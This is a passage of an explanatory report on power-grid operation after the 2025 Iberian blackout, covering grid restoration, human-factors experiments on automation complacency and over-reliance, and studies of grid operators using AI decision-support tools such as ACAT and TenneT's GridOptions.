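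An automatic scheme in Spain would probably have disconnected some of the same reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. But it would also have reconnected them when the voltage rose, without waiting for an operator to notice. If engineers set its thresholds too close together, it could keep switching reactors on and off and make voltage swings worse. They would also have to divide the work among substations so that twenty reactors do not all respond when three would be enough. People can make these decisions carefully in advance, as they can with the limits on the pre-approved rules described earlier.

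The panel wants wind and solar plants to control voltage automatically wherever possible. These plants can adjust continuously, unlike reactors, which only switch on or off. The panel also recommends smoothing sudden changes in the plants' output, so that voltage doesn't jump when the market price changes. It wants emergency schemes to detect fast voltage changes before relays start disconnecting plants, and load shedding to avoid circuits that are supplying power to the grid.

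The panel's recommendations leave the slower tasks to people. Operators should be able to see how much reactive power they have in reserve, and grid companies should check the relay settings at power plants and examine every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. If Spain had routinely examined such disconnections, those of the previous weeks might have revealed which plants would disconnect too early. The panel also wants Spain to adopt the 420 kV limit, which would leave some margin between the voltage that sets off an alarm and the voltage that trips a plant.

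In June 2025, before the panel finished its work, Spain's energy regulator approved a revised voltage control procedure that allows renewable plants to take part. But in October, Red Eléctrica told the regulator about new sudden voltage variations over the previous two weeks, according to *Is another major blackout on its way to Spain?*, an article carried by the news aggregator Briefly. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, so Red Eléctrica and the regulator can decide how quickly to introduce automatic reactors.

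Other countries also have reason to take overvoltage seriously. North Macedonia had an overvoltage blackout in May 2025, a month after Spain's. EPRI describes it as a simpler event, in which high voltage at night caused relays to disconnect the grid's transformers.

### Restarting the grid

People needed most of a day to rebuild the Iberian grid after automatic devices had shut it down in seconds. Portugal's grid company finished at 00:22 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's finished at about 04:00, nearly 16 hours after it. Both worked from restoration plans they had prepared in advance.

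Operators extended the working grids of France and Morocco into Spain from the borders, one line and substation at a time, while using black starts elsewhere. Most power plants need electricity from the grid to run their pumps and controls, but a few, often hydroelectric, can start without it. Such a plant energizes a nearby line, supplies a small group of customers and then provides power to start the next plant. This creates an electrical island, which operators enlarge until they can connect it to another.

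A small island is hard to keep stable. If it has 100 MW of generation and operators reconnect a neighbourhood that uses 10 MW, demand jumps by a tenth of the island's capacity. The same neighbourhood would hardly matter on the whole Iberian grid, which was supplying about 31,500 MW before the blackout, according to Digital Substation. Operators must coordinate each step with the plant that will supply the extra power, and watch the voltage, because newly energized lines carry almost no load and produce surplus reactive power.

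Power Magazine lists failed islands in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, where operators eventually restored power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start plants had difficulty starting. Elsewhere, solar panels that operators could neither see nor control began producing power as soon as their lines were live, which upset the island's balance.

Because the plan allowed for both methods, a region where black start failed could still be restored by the other method, though later. By 18:36 a line from Spain had reconnected Portugal to the continental grid. Operators could recognize that one approach had failed and try another, which had been impossible during the collapse. The designers of a pre-programmed scheme could not easily have listed every combination of plants that would fail to start.

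Restoration depended heavily on the telephone, which was a weak point. The grid companies' own voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and power plants failed. An operator who cannot reach a plant does not know whether it is ready for more load, and has to wait or take a risk. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for voice links and measurements, independent of public telephone networks. It also recommends realistic black-start tests and joint restoration exercises at least every three years, so that grid operators and the staff they call have practised together before a real blackout.

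## Experiments on complacency and over-reliance

EPRI raised the possibility that frequent, harmless voltage violations had made Spanish operators less sensitive to them, but a single blackout has no comparison group. In an experiment, researchers can create one by showing every participant the same fault and varying one feature of the automation. They can also give everyone enough time and information to notice when the automation fails. If participants still miss the failure, the likely cause is too little checking or misplaced trust.

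None of the experiments described here used grid operators. Most used students, and a few used pilots, doctors or licensed nuclear crews.

### Watching an automated monitor

The classic experiment is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. In a simplified flight simulation, 24 participants had to steer, manage fuel, and monitor automation that detected and corrected engine malfunctions, all at the same time. If the automation missed a malfunction, the participant had to catch it.

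Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the automation handled the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants caught 82% of the malfunctions that the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant.

In a rough calculation, constant-reliability automation that handles 14 of 16 malfunctions misses 12.5% of them. If people catch a third of those, about 8% of all malfunctions go unnoticed. Variable-reliability automation misses 28% on average, but if people catch 82% of those, only 5% go unnoticed. Fewer malfunctions therefore go unnoticed with the less reliable automation, though people have to do much more work. This doesn't justify making software worse, but a grid company that improves its software can't assume its operators will keep catching the same share of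 errors.

In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly all of the misses. They could recognise a miss, but seldom looked for one when they had other work to do.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that checking automation infrequently may be reasonable. A person with several tasks should spend the least time checking whatever fails least often, and even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To prove complacency, a researcher therefore has to specify how much checking the task required and show that the participant did less, since a missed failure alone does not prove it.

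People can also take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. All the students had the same gauges, which were always correct, and some also had an automated aid that usually announced important events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of those events.

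### Accepting a false diagnosis

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered Moray and Inagaki's objection in 2008 by directly measuring how participants checked an automated aid. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process while the aid diagnosed faults and advised how to deal with them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a later version of the task, which simulates the life-support system of a space capsule. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on the relevant tank, flow meter or graph, and then appears for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses, so researchers can compare the readings a participant opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis.

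When the aid gave a false diagnosis, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 40%. In a related experiment, 75% followed the false diagnosis. The catch rates were therefore 79% and 25%, compared with the 70% assumed in the earlier calculation of what a veto is worth. Most of the participants who followed false advice had been accepting diagnoses without checking them properly. Few of those who had opened all the necessary readings did so.

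Bahner and her colleagues also tested a remedy by letting some participants see the aid fail during training. These participants later checked its diagnoses significantly more than the others did, though still not always completely. The experiment was too small to show whether the training also reduced the number of people who followed false advice. One trained participant did so, compared with four of the others, and if the 24 participants were split evenly, that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

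Manzey and colleagues then compared three aids, and included a group with no aid. The first aid only diagnosed the fault. The second also recommended a repair, which the participant had to carry out. The third, the most automated, carried out the repair itself once the participant approved. The 56 participants were engineering students new to the task.

All the aids improved performance as long as they worked. Unexpectedly, unchecked acceptance did not increase with the degree of automation. Participants relied too much on a diagnosis alone as well as on a complete repair plan. This means that a grid company also needs to check the output of a tool that only reports what is wrong.

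In a second experiment, one failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of good experience. The results also suggested three ways people come to accept false advice. Some don't open all the relevant readings. Some open them, see that they contradict the aid, and decide to trust the aid anyway. Others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. A log showing that an operator opened the right screen before approving an action is therefore weak evidence that the operator really checked the aid's advice.

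Professionals make such mistakes too. Manzey and colleagues recount an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the information was false. Their performance fell more with the aid that recommended an action, which contradicts the Berlin students' results. The pilots may have had less opportunity to question a specific instruction because they had to respond in flight to a dangerous condition.

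### Does more automation make failures worse?

Sometimes an aid stops working altogether and the person has to do its job by hand. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid had a higher degree if it left less of a function to the person or if it covered later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the nickname for the pattern they expected: the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

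Many of the original papers did not report how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used only rankings. It ranked the aids in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls:

τ = (C − D) / √[(N − T_a)(N − T_p)]

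N is the number of pairs of aids. C is the number of pairs in which people performed better with the more automated aid, and D is the number in which they performed worse. T_a is the number of pairs tied on automation, and T_p is the number tied on performance. Suppose people perform equally well with two of three aids and worse with the most automated one. Performance is worse with the more automated aid in two of the three pairs and tied in the other, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

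| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation usually improved performance while the automation worked and often worsened it after the automation failed. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five found a decline with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found an improvement. These counts don't measure the size of the decline, so a one-second delay and a ten-minute delay count equally if both are statistically significant.

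The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off becomes much sharper when automation goes from analysing the situation to selecting an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the state of the system.

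Designers of control rooms would most like to use this finding, but it has the weakest support. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. One was the comparison of three aids described above, in which people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the aid that carried out repairs itself. Those who received recommendations and carried them out by hand did no worse than those who received only diagnoses. A decision support tool for a grid works much like the aid that gave recommendations, since the operator carries out the action. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that such a tool would leave operators less able to work without it, at least over a few hours.

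The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and Air Force personnel new to the task in another. Only three experiments used experts, and one of these, with air traffic controllers, found no relationship between the degree of automation and any of the measures.

### Licensed nuclear crews

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such results apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether the existing data could support design decisions for complex workplaces. They then tested the predictions in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room.

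Licensed crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. During some of the tests, a valve failed to close. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that more automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures or reduce their workload. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts.

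Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure did not test their prediction, because the stuck valve was part of the plant and the computer support kept working. Their prediction concerns cases in which the support disappears, recommends a wrong step or fails to report a problem. A tool that helps a crew manage faults might well improve how the crew handles a stuck valve.

This objection is hard to answer, and it matters for power grids. A line that trips while the decision support tool is working is like the stuck valve, and the crews' results suggest that operators with more automation could handle it as well as before. FirstEnergy's alarm failure is like the case that the nuclear study did not test.

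The two sides also disagree about what awareness means. Jamieson and Skraaning asked crews which measurements mattered most in the plant's current state. Wickens and colleagues consider this partly a test of general knowledge, because a person can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The criticism is fair, but general knowledge alone would not explain why the same crews scored higher with more automation.

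Another complaint is that each version of the experiment had only eight crews. Suppose eight crews each try two degrees of automation, and the average difference in performance is half the standard deviation of that difference across crews. A standard test would detect it only about 23% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the average difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations. The nuclear study could easily have missed a moderate decline in performance. Low statistical power does not explain the rise in awareness, however, because the study did detect that.

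Wickens and colleagues also point out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal operation with losses after a failure. The crews reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because the crews' performance did not decline. People can misjudge their own performance, but they may also notice a loss of involvement before it causes a measurable error.

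Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Wickens and Onnasch wrote the meta-analysis, while Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already described their earlier work as a road to disillusionment with this type of theory. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues treat the question as open and ask for more research of the same kind, and the evidence supports this more modest view. The nuclear study is a good reason not to apply numbers from student experiments to expert crews, but it does not show that expert crews cope well when their tools fail.

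Grid companies have to choose whether automation waits for a person's approval (a human in the loop) or acts unless the person vetoes the action. The US nuclear regulator has compared these two arrangements. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two simulator studies in which participants worked as reactor operators in three-person crews. The veto arrangement led to faster responses in some tasks, but it did not consistently reduce workload, and it increased the feeling of time pressure on some of the simpler tasks. With only a veto, a person has to check the action before a deadline instead of having the automation wait.

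That deadline may also make people check more. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent more time verifying its diagnoses, and then did better when the aid failed. This result is only suggestive, because the groups differed in time pressure and were still learning the task.

### What reduces over-reliance

The simplest remedy for complacency is to tell people to pay attention. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) gave participants supervising a simulated process instructions designed to make them feel either more or less engaged and accountable. After several routine faults, the diagnostic aid failed at the same time as another fault occurred. Diagnosis and fault management became significantly worse, with comparatively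 few differences between the two instruction groups.

Holding people accountable for their decisions may work better than a general instruction to stay alert. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to look for evidence, which a general instruction does not provide.

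Warnings about automation bias have worked poorly even with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) gave some airline crews explicit training about the bias and others display prompts to verify automated information (*Aircrews and Automation Bias*). Neither had a measurable effect. After a false engine-fire warning, some crew members remembered supporting signs of a fire that had never appeared on their instruments. A prompt to check would not help much if people misremember what the check showed.

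A 2025 trial with AI advice supports the same conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was without these errors. General training did not enable the doctors to filter out the errors, but no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show how far bad advice pulled them below their unaided performance.

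Explaining an AI's recommendations can make over-reliance worse, though it is a popular remedy. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A plausible explanation can sound like evidence even when it only restates how the software reached its answer.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 participants solve mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. For a grid operator, a short list of the line flows before and after a switching action, with the meter readings that would reveal a mistake, may be more useful than a paragraph about why the software recommends the action.

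Another approach requires people to think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. In one version, participants made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In other versions, they had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs led participants to accept wrong advice less often than ordinary explanations did. But participants disliked the most effective versions the most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

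Manual practice, which Bainbridge recommended, is the last remedy with a measured effect. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that people who briefly took back control of a monitoring task later caught more of the automation's failures than people whose task stayed automated throughout.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Showing people failures of the aid in training | More checking, but not always complete |
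| Short periods of manual control | More automation failures caught afterwards |
| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance | Fewer errors |
| Deciding before seeing the advice, waiting for it or asking for it | Less acceptance of wrong advice, but unpopular |
| Explanations | Helpful if they make checking easy; otherwise they can increase acceptance of wrong advice |
| Instructions to stay attentive | Few differences |
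| Training about automation bias and prompts to verify | No measurable effect on airline crews |
| Clearer displays of what the automation is doing | Recommended; the 2014 meta-analysis found no effect but had little power to detect one |
| Making people aware of automation bias, as EU law requires | Recommended; similar training and warnings have had little effect |

The last row reflects a gap between law and psychology. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on AI providers, although the bias also depends on the person's motivation and organisation. A software supplier can display a warning, but only the grid company can schedule manual practice or give its operators time to check.

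Most of these remedies also take time. Forming an independent opinion first may be practical for day-ahead plans and slowly developing overloads, but if a line will reach its limit in nine minutes, an operator who spends three of them doing so has used a third of the available time.

### What transfers to a grid control room

Automation fails much less often on a grid than in a laboratory. In the 1993 experiment, even the more reliable constant automation missed 12 malfunctions an hour. A tool that makes 40 recommendations an hour, with one error in 10,000, makes a mistake about once every 250 hours, or 21 twelve-hour shifts. Operators would probably check such a tool less than participants checked theirs, though no one has tested error rates nearly that low. It is also unclear how long one experience of failure keeps people careful. The training effect that Bahner and her colleagues measured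 might last for months or fade within weeks, and a grid company needs to know which before deciding how often to repeat the training.

Companies could measure this by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator exercises at different intervals after training. The exercises should include errors caused by faulty meter data, because operators find these the hardest to catch. Some exercises should contain no errors, because operators who know that every exercise contains one will look for it.

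An operator may also be on duty all night, whereas participants in the 1993 experiments worked in half-hour sessions. Long shifts bring fatigue and boredom, though telephone calls and switching work break the monotony. This work helps operators stay familiar with the grid but also competes for their attention. In the 1993 experiments, participants who monitored automation of constant reliability while doing other tasks missed most of its failures, whereas participants with no other task caught nearly all of them. Operators may therefore be more likely to miss automation failures on a busy evening than on a quiet night.

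Expertise should help operators recognise a recommendation that makes no physical sense. Students who have just learned a task lack this knowledge, so their results probably exaggerate how often an experienced operator would accept a crude error. Expertise is less useful when the advice is plausible and consistent with the data on the screen. The airline crews showed automation bias just as pilots flying alone had, so teams offer less protection than one might expect. Each member may assume that another has checked.

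Finally, a student who accepts a false diagnosis in an experiment doesn't cause a power outage. Real consequences should make operators more careful, and the experiments on accountability support that. But those consequences could also make operators reluctant to overrule the software, because they would have to explain why they rejected a correct recommendation but could blame the software if they followed a wrong one. Operators have a good reason to stop objecting if their company punishes them more severely for rejecting correct recommendations than for following wrong ones.

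## Studies of grid operators working with AI advice

There is much less research on grid operators than there is laboratory work. The most detailed trial of an AI recommender for grid operation had one participant, and the main study of a tool in a working control room had eight. Neither measured how often operators accept wrong advice, but both give some idea of why operators ignore a tool and which checks they skip.

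### A recommender that its only tester often ignored

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, built a prototype called the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT). When contingency analysis shows that losing one element would overload a line or push a voltage out of range, ACAT recommends a sequence of actions to prevent this.

ACAT's developers simulated many states of one grid, with varying demand and generation. They ran contingency analysis on each state and used the results to train a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples. When a new problem appears, a separate algorithm compares the grid's current state with states known to be stable and works out a sequence of steps to reach one without the violation. The neural network then checks whether these steps would cause new violations, and the operator sees the sequence as text on a large monitor.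 At the time of the trial, ACAT could handle only the loss of lines and transformers, on a single grid model with a fixed layout.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) reports the trial. The only participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several power companies and had control room experience. Over three part-days in a replica control room, he trained on a standard test grid and then worked through seven scenarios, both with and without ACAT.

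After each trial with ACAT, he rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how reliable, competent and understandable it seemed, how much faith he had in it, and how attached he was to it. After trials without it, he answered the same questions about the written operating procedures. The researchers measured his workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They also recorded his heartbeat with a chest harness, because the time between beats varies less when people work harder mentally.

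His trust in ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 in five of the scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. His own workload ratings hardly differed between the two. The heart measurements suggested higher workload with ACAT in three scenarios and lower workload in one, and were mixed or unusable in the rest.

He distrusted ACAT mostly for practical reasons. It identified equipment by node numbers, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. It often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants, both common remedies. He reported that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself. He often disregarded the advice, according to a companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability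 Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022).

Unsurprisingly, then, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on how quickly he worked. In one scenario he took almost twice as long with ACAT, but his solution disturbed the grid about half as much, with a penalty score of 182 instead of 369. The researchers count this as a case where the tool helped. But he had seen the scenario before, and another run without ACAT scored 285, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

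In another scenario, the operator made a mistake that better advice would not have prevented. With ACAT available, he found a plan in the study simulator that removed every violation. On the console that represented the real grid, he then left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that he didn't need it. Some violations remained. E.ON's operators made a similar mistake in 2006, when they acted on a plan they had not tested. Software could catch such mistakes by checking the actions the operator enters as well as the plan he studied.

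Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that operators' workload might fall if they trusted ACAT enough to accept its recommendations quickly. It probably would, but partly because they would check less, which is how participants in the laboratory experiments came to follow false advice. The engineer was right to be suspicious of this prototype. He was the only participant, and the study does not show whether other operators would be as sceptical or whether he would have stayed sceptical after a year of good recommendations.

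### How GridOptions finds its plans

The GridOptions tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT is further along, because operators have it in their control room. It searches for ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when a line is overloaded or would be after an outage, but only by changing how lines connect inside substations. Opening a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two busbars, separates lines that were connected and shifts power onto other paths. This costs far less than paying power plants to change their output.

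The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of substation layouts. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where many solar parks want to connect. If each substation had, for example, one layout with its coupler closed and four with it open, there would be almost two million combinations. The tool allows at most three open couplers at a time, which would leave 5,989. It still has to test these for every time step of the day and for the loss of each element.

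The search has five stages:

1. A fast, simplified calculation estimates the flows for every permitted layout, first with all equipment in service and then after each possible outage.
2. The tool keeps layouts that stay within limits, and prefers those that work for many hours in a row.
3. It combines these layouts into plans for the whole day. A plan specifies the layout at each time step.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks the best few in each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
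5. The simulator that TenneT uses in its normal operations runs a full contingency analysis on these plans, and the operator sees the results.

The third stage explains why the plans differ. A good plan should keep line loading low, both normally and after an outage, but it should also need little switching and few open couplers. These aims conflict. In simplified form, the cost of a plan is

cost = L + w × n

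where L is the highest line loading in per cent, n is the number of switching actions, and w states how many percentage points of loading one switching action is worth avoiding. Suppose plan A reaches 96% with two actions and plan B reaches 84% with six. If w is 1, plan A costs 98 and plan B costs 90, so B is better. If w is 4, they cost 104 and 108, so A is better. The tool doesn't settle on one set of weights. It draws many sets at random and finds the cheapest plans for each.

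When an AI tool offers several plans, operators can see what each one achieves and what it leaves unsolved. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that giving evidence for and against several options makes better use of human expertise than a recommendation that people can only accept or reject. They expect it to reduce both excessive reliance on the tool and excessive distrust. This is plausible, since an operator comparing two plans must at least look at the differences. It is also easier to reject a plan when another one is ready.

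But all of these plans come from the same forecast and grid model, so one bad forecast can make all 30 fail. Comparing plans also takes time. At two minutes each, 25 plans would take 50 minutes, which is possible the evening before but not when a line will reach its limit in nine minutes.

TenneT's developers recognised part of this problem. They judged that new plans every day would take too long to compute and would overwhelm operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before using it. The first deployment therefore tests the same short list of plans against each day's forecast. The developers search for better plans separately and update the list perhaps once a month, after going through the new ones with operators. This probably misses some of the best solutions, but it lets operators learn the plans in calm conditions.

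### From a forecast to a switching order

On one day that Viebahn and colleagues describe, the usual layout, with every coupler closed, would have left the grid vulnerable for many hours to overloads if an element failed. A plan that switched two substations in the morning removed the problem in all but one time step.

An operator starts preparing for such a day the evening before, when the forecasts for demand, wind and sun are ready. The table covers the case from then through the switching. The errors in the last column are inferred from how the tool works, because nobody has tested operators with faulty plans.

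| Stage | What the operator does | Errors the operator could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Chooses the day and the version of the forecast and grid model | An old forecast, or a model that includes a line out for maintenance |
| Problem | Looks at which hours and lines are overloaded in the usual layout | An overload that makes no sense for the expected weather |
| Comparison | Adds other plans to the overview and compares them | A plan that leaves an important hour unsolved or needs too much switching |
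| Details | Opens the results for each possible outage | A dangerous outage hidden behind a good overall figure |
| Substation drawing | Sees exactly which switches must move | A switch that is faulty or that nobody can operate remotely |
| Switching | Carries out the plan and watches the flows | A flow that changes in the wrong direction after the first step |

The first stage matters most, because the choice of data determines everything the operator sees later. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contains flaws, and they want later versions to test plans again on the measured state of the grid. The first version's search did not account for voltage or for the angle differences that can make it unsafe to close a coupler, so an operator has to consider whether the switching in a promising plan is possible.

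The operator also has to decide how long to wait. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overload is due at 11:00 and the switching takes 30 minutes to organise and carry out, the operator can wait until 10:30 and use a better forecast. But if the only fallback is to start a power plant, which takes two hours, the operator has to decide on the fallback by 9:00. An operator who first examines the switching plan closely at 10:15 and finds an error has no alternative left. The deadline for checking a plan therefore depends on the slowest fallback, and can be much earlier than the deadline for carrying out the plan.

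Operators at TenneT described this conflict between uncertainty and time pressure when they reasoned aloud in the two sessions mentioned earlier. Both senior and regional operators took part, but Koster and colleagues do not say how many. Two sessions are enough to show designers that the conflict exists, but not how often operators decide too early or too late, or whether a tool would improve their timing.

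### What TenneT measured

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a usability study with all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each operator first went through 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed any of them. Four completed all the tasks without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

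Three of the eight then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. The researchers had chosen two for doing very well on the first tasks and the third for doing less well. The three participants rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The trust score from all eight was 69, which the researchers call moderate.

A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were too easy to reveal much about real work, though they were presumably a good test of whether operators could navigate the screens. As Viebahn and colleagues point out, the tool never offered a poor plan during the study, so the study could not measure how often operators would catch one. It also did not compare these operators with others working without the tool.

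In the recordings, operators followed almost exactly the path that the designers expected, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to move. Skipping it saves time and is normally harmless, but the drawing is an operator's last chance before switching to notice that a familiar plan now contains an unfamiliar step. Some of the other operators also needed help with this part of the tool.

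The clearest reported benefit of GridOptions is the quality of its plans. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues found that relatively simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, and they report a significant improvement over the plans operators often consider. These are the developers' own calculations, and they leave a fuller analysis of many congested days to a later article. The calculations compare plans and do not measure what operators chose or whether the choices were right.

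A small study could measure how often TenneT's operators catch faulty plans. Suppose each of the eight operators reviewed five faulty plans mixed in with many good ones. If they caught 28 of the 40 faulty plans, the catch rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice, because one careless operator could miss all five. Even so, the catch rate would be a far better measure of the value of the operators' approval than a usability score.

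### What Nordic operators expect

In *Being in Control* (2025), Signe Svensson of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden asked people in the industry how automation is changing their work. She interviewed 18 people in the Nordic countries, nine of whom had worked as operators. The others were mainly specialists in how people work with machines. They came from hydroelectric and nuclear plants as well as grid companies. She then collected completed questionnaires from 15 operators at Nordic grid companies.

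| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated support tools will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| The current tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with the current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The counts were calculated from the percentages that Svensson reports. Operators wanted more automation but disliked much of the software they already had. Several complained that their companies introduced buggy tools without enough training. One wrote that training is sometimes "equal to learning by doing". Another complained that many different alarms have the same priority, which makes it hard to know which ones need a reaction.

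Much of the demand for automation comes from a change in the electricity market. Nordic grid companies are moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods. If balancing one period took an operator ten minutes, for example, the work would grow from ten minutes an hour to forty. One operator wrote that everything would have to be automated because people could not do their current manual tasks every 15 minutes. At that pace, it becomes harder to have a person approve each action, whatever the company's policy is.

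Interviewees expected important decisions to move to an earlier stage. One said operators, who now normally decide closer to the time of operation, would increasingly make decisions about the data that goes into the calculations. If so, a company that only adds an approval button at the end of the process will give operators control at the wrong point.

The respondents also knew the problem that Bainbridge described. One asked whether operators would keep their manual procedures fresh "or will we forget how to do it without automation". An interviewee pointed out that operators now get much of their training from ordinary work, so they will need more formal training if a computer makes most of the decisions. But one power system analyst complained of having to double-check everything and wanted to calculate once and "trust the processes". That would remove a safeguard wherever the second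 check uses separate evidence.

These answers are opinions, mostly about automation in general, so they don't measure how well operators perform with AI advice. The sample was also small, and Svensson could not establish how many operators had received the questionnaire. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, nine optimists would be consistent with a true share of about 32% to 84%. The operators' detailed complaints are more useful than the percentages, because a company can check whether its own tools have the same faults.

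### Approval by habit

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned U.S. utilities, notes that the paper links interest in AI to the grid's growing complexity. NERC holds that operators should have the final say, but warns that their control becomes nominal if they approve AI recommendations out of habit.

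A company could easily overlook an operator's habit of approving every recommendation. Suppose a tool makes an average of one error per 1,000 recommendations. In a typical run of 1,000, an operator who checks perfectly would approve 999, and one who always presses OK would approve all 1,000. About 37% of such runs would contain no error, and the two operators' approval records would then be identical. To tell the operators apart, the company has to test them with recommendations it knows are wrong.

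NERC's paper also includes an industry survey. Such a survey can show what companies report using or planning to use, but the managers who answer it cannot know how often their operators would notice bad advice unless they have tested this.

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on the growing use of AI in grid operation. In 2024 it warned that reducing human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI-driven results affect the grid. That makes oversight hard to restore, because if a company discovers a problem after several years, few operators may still understand the task well enough to take it back.

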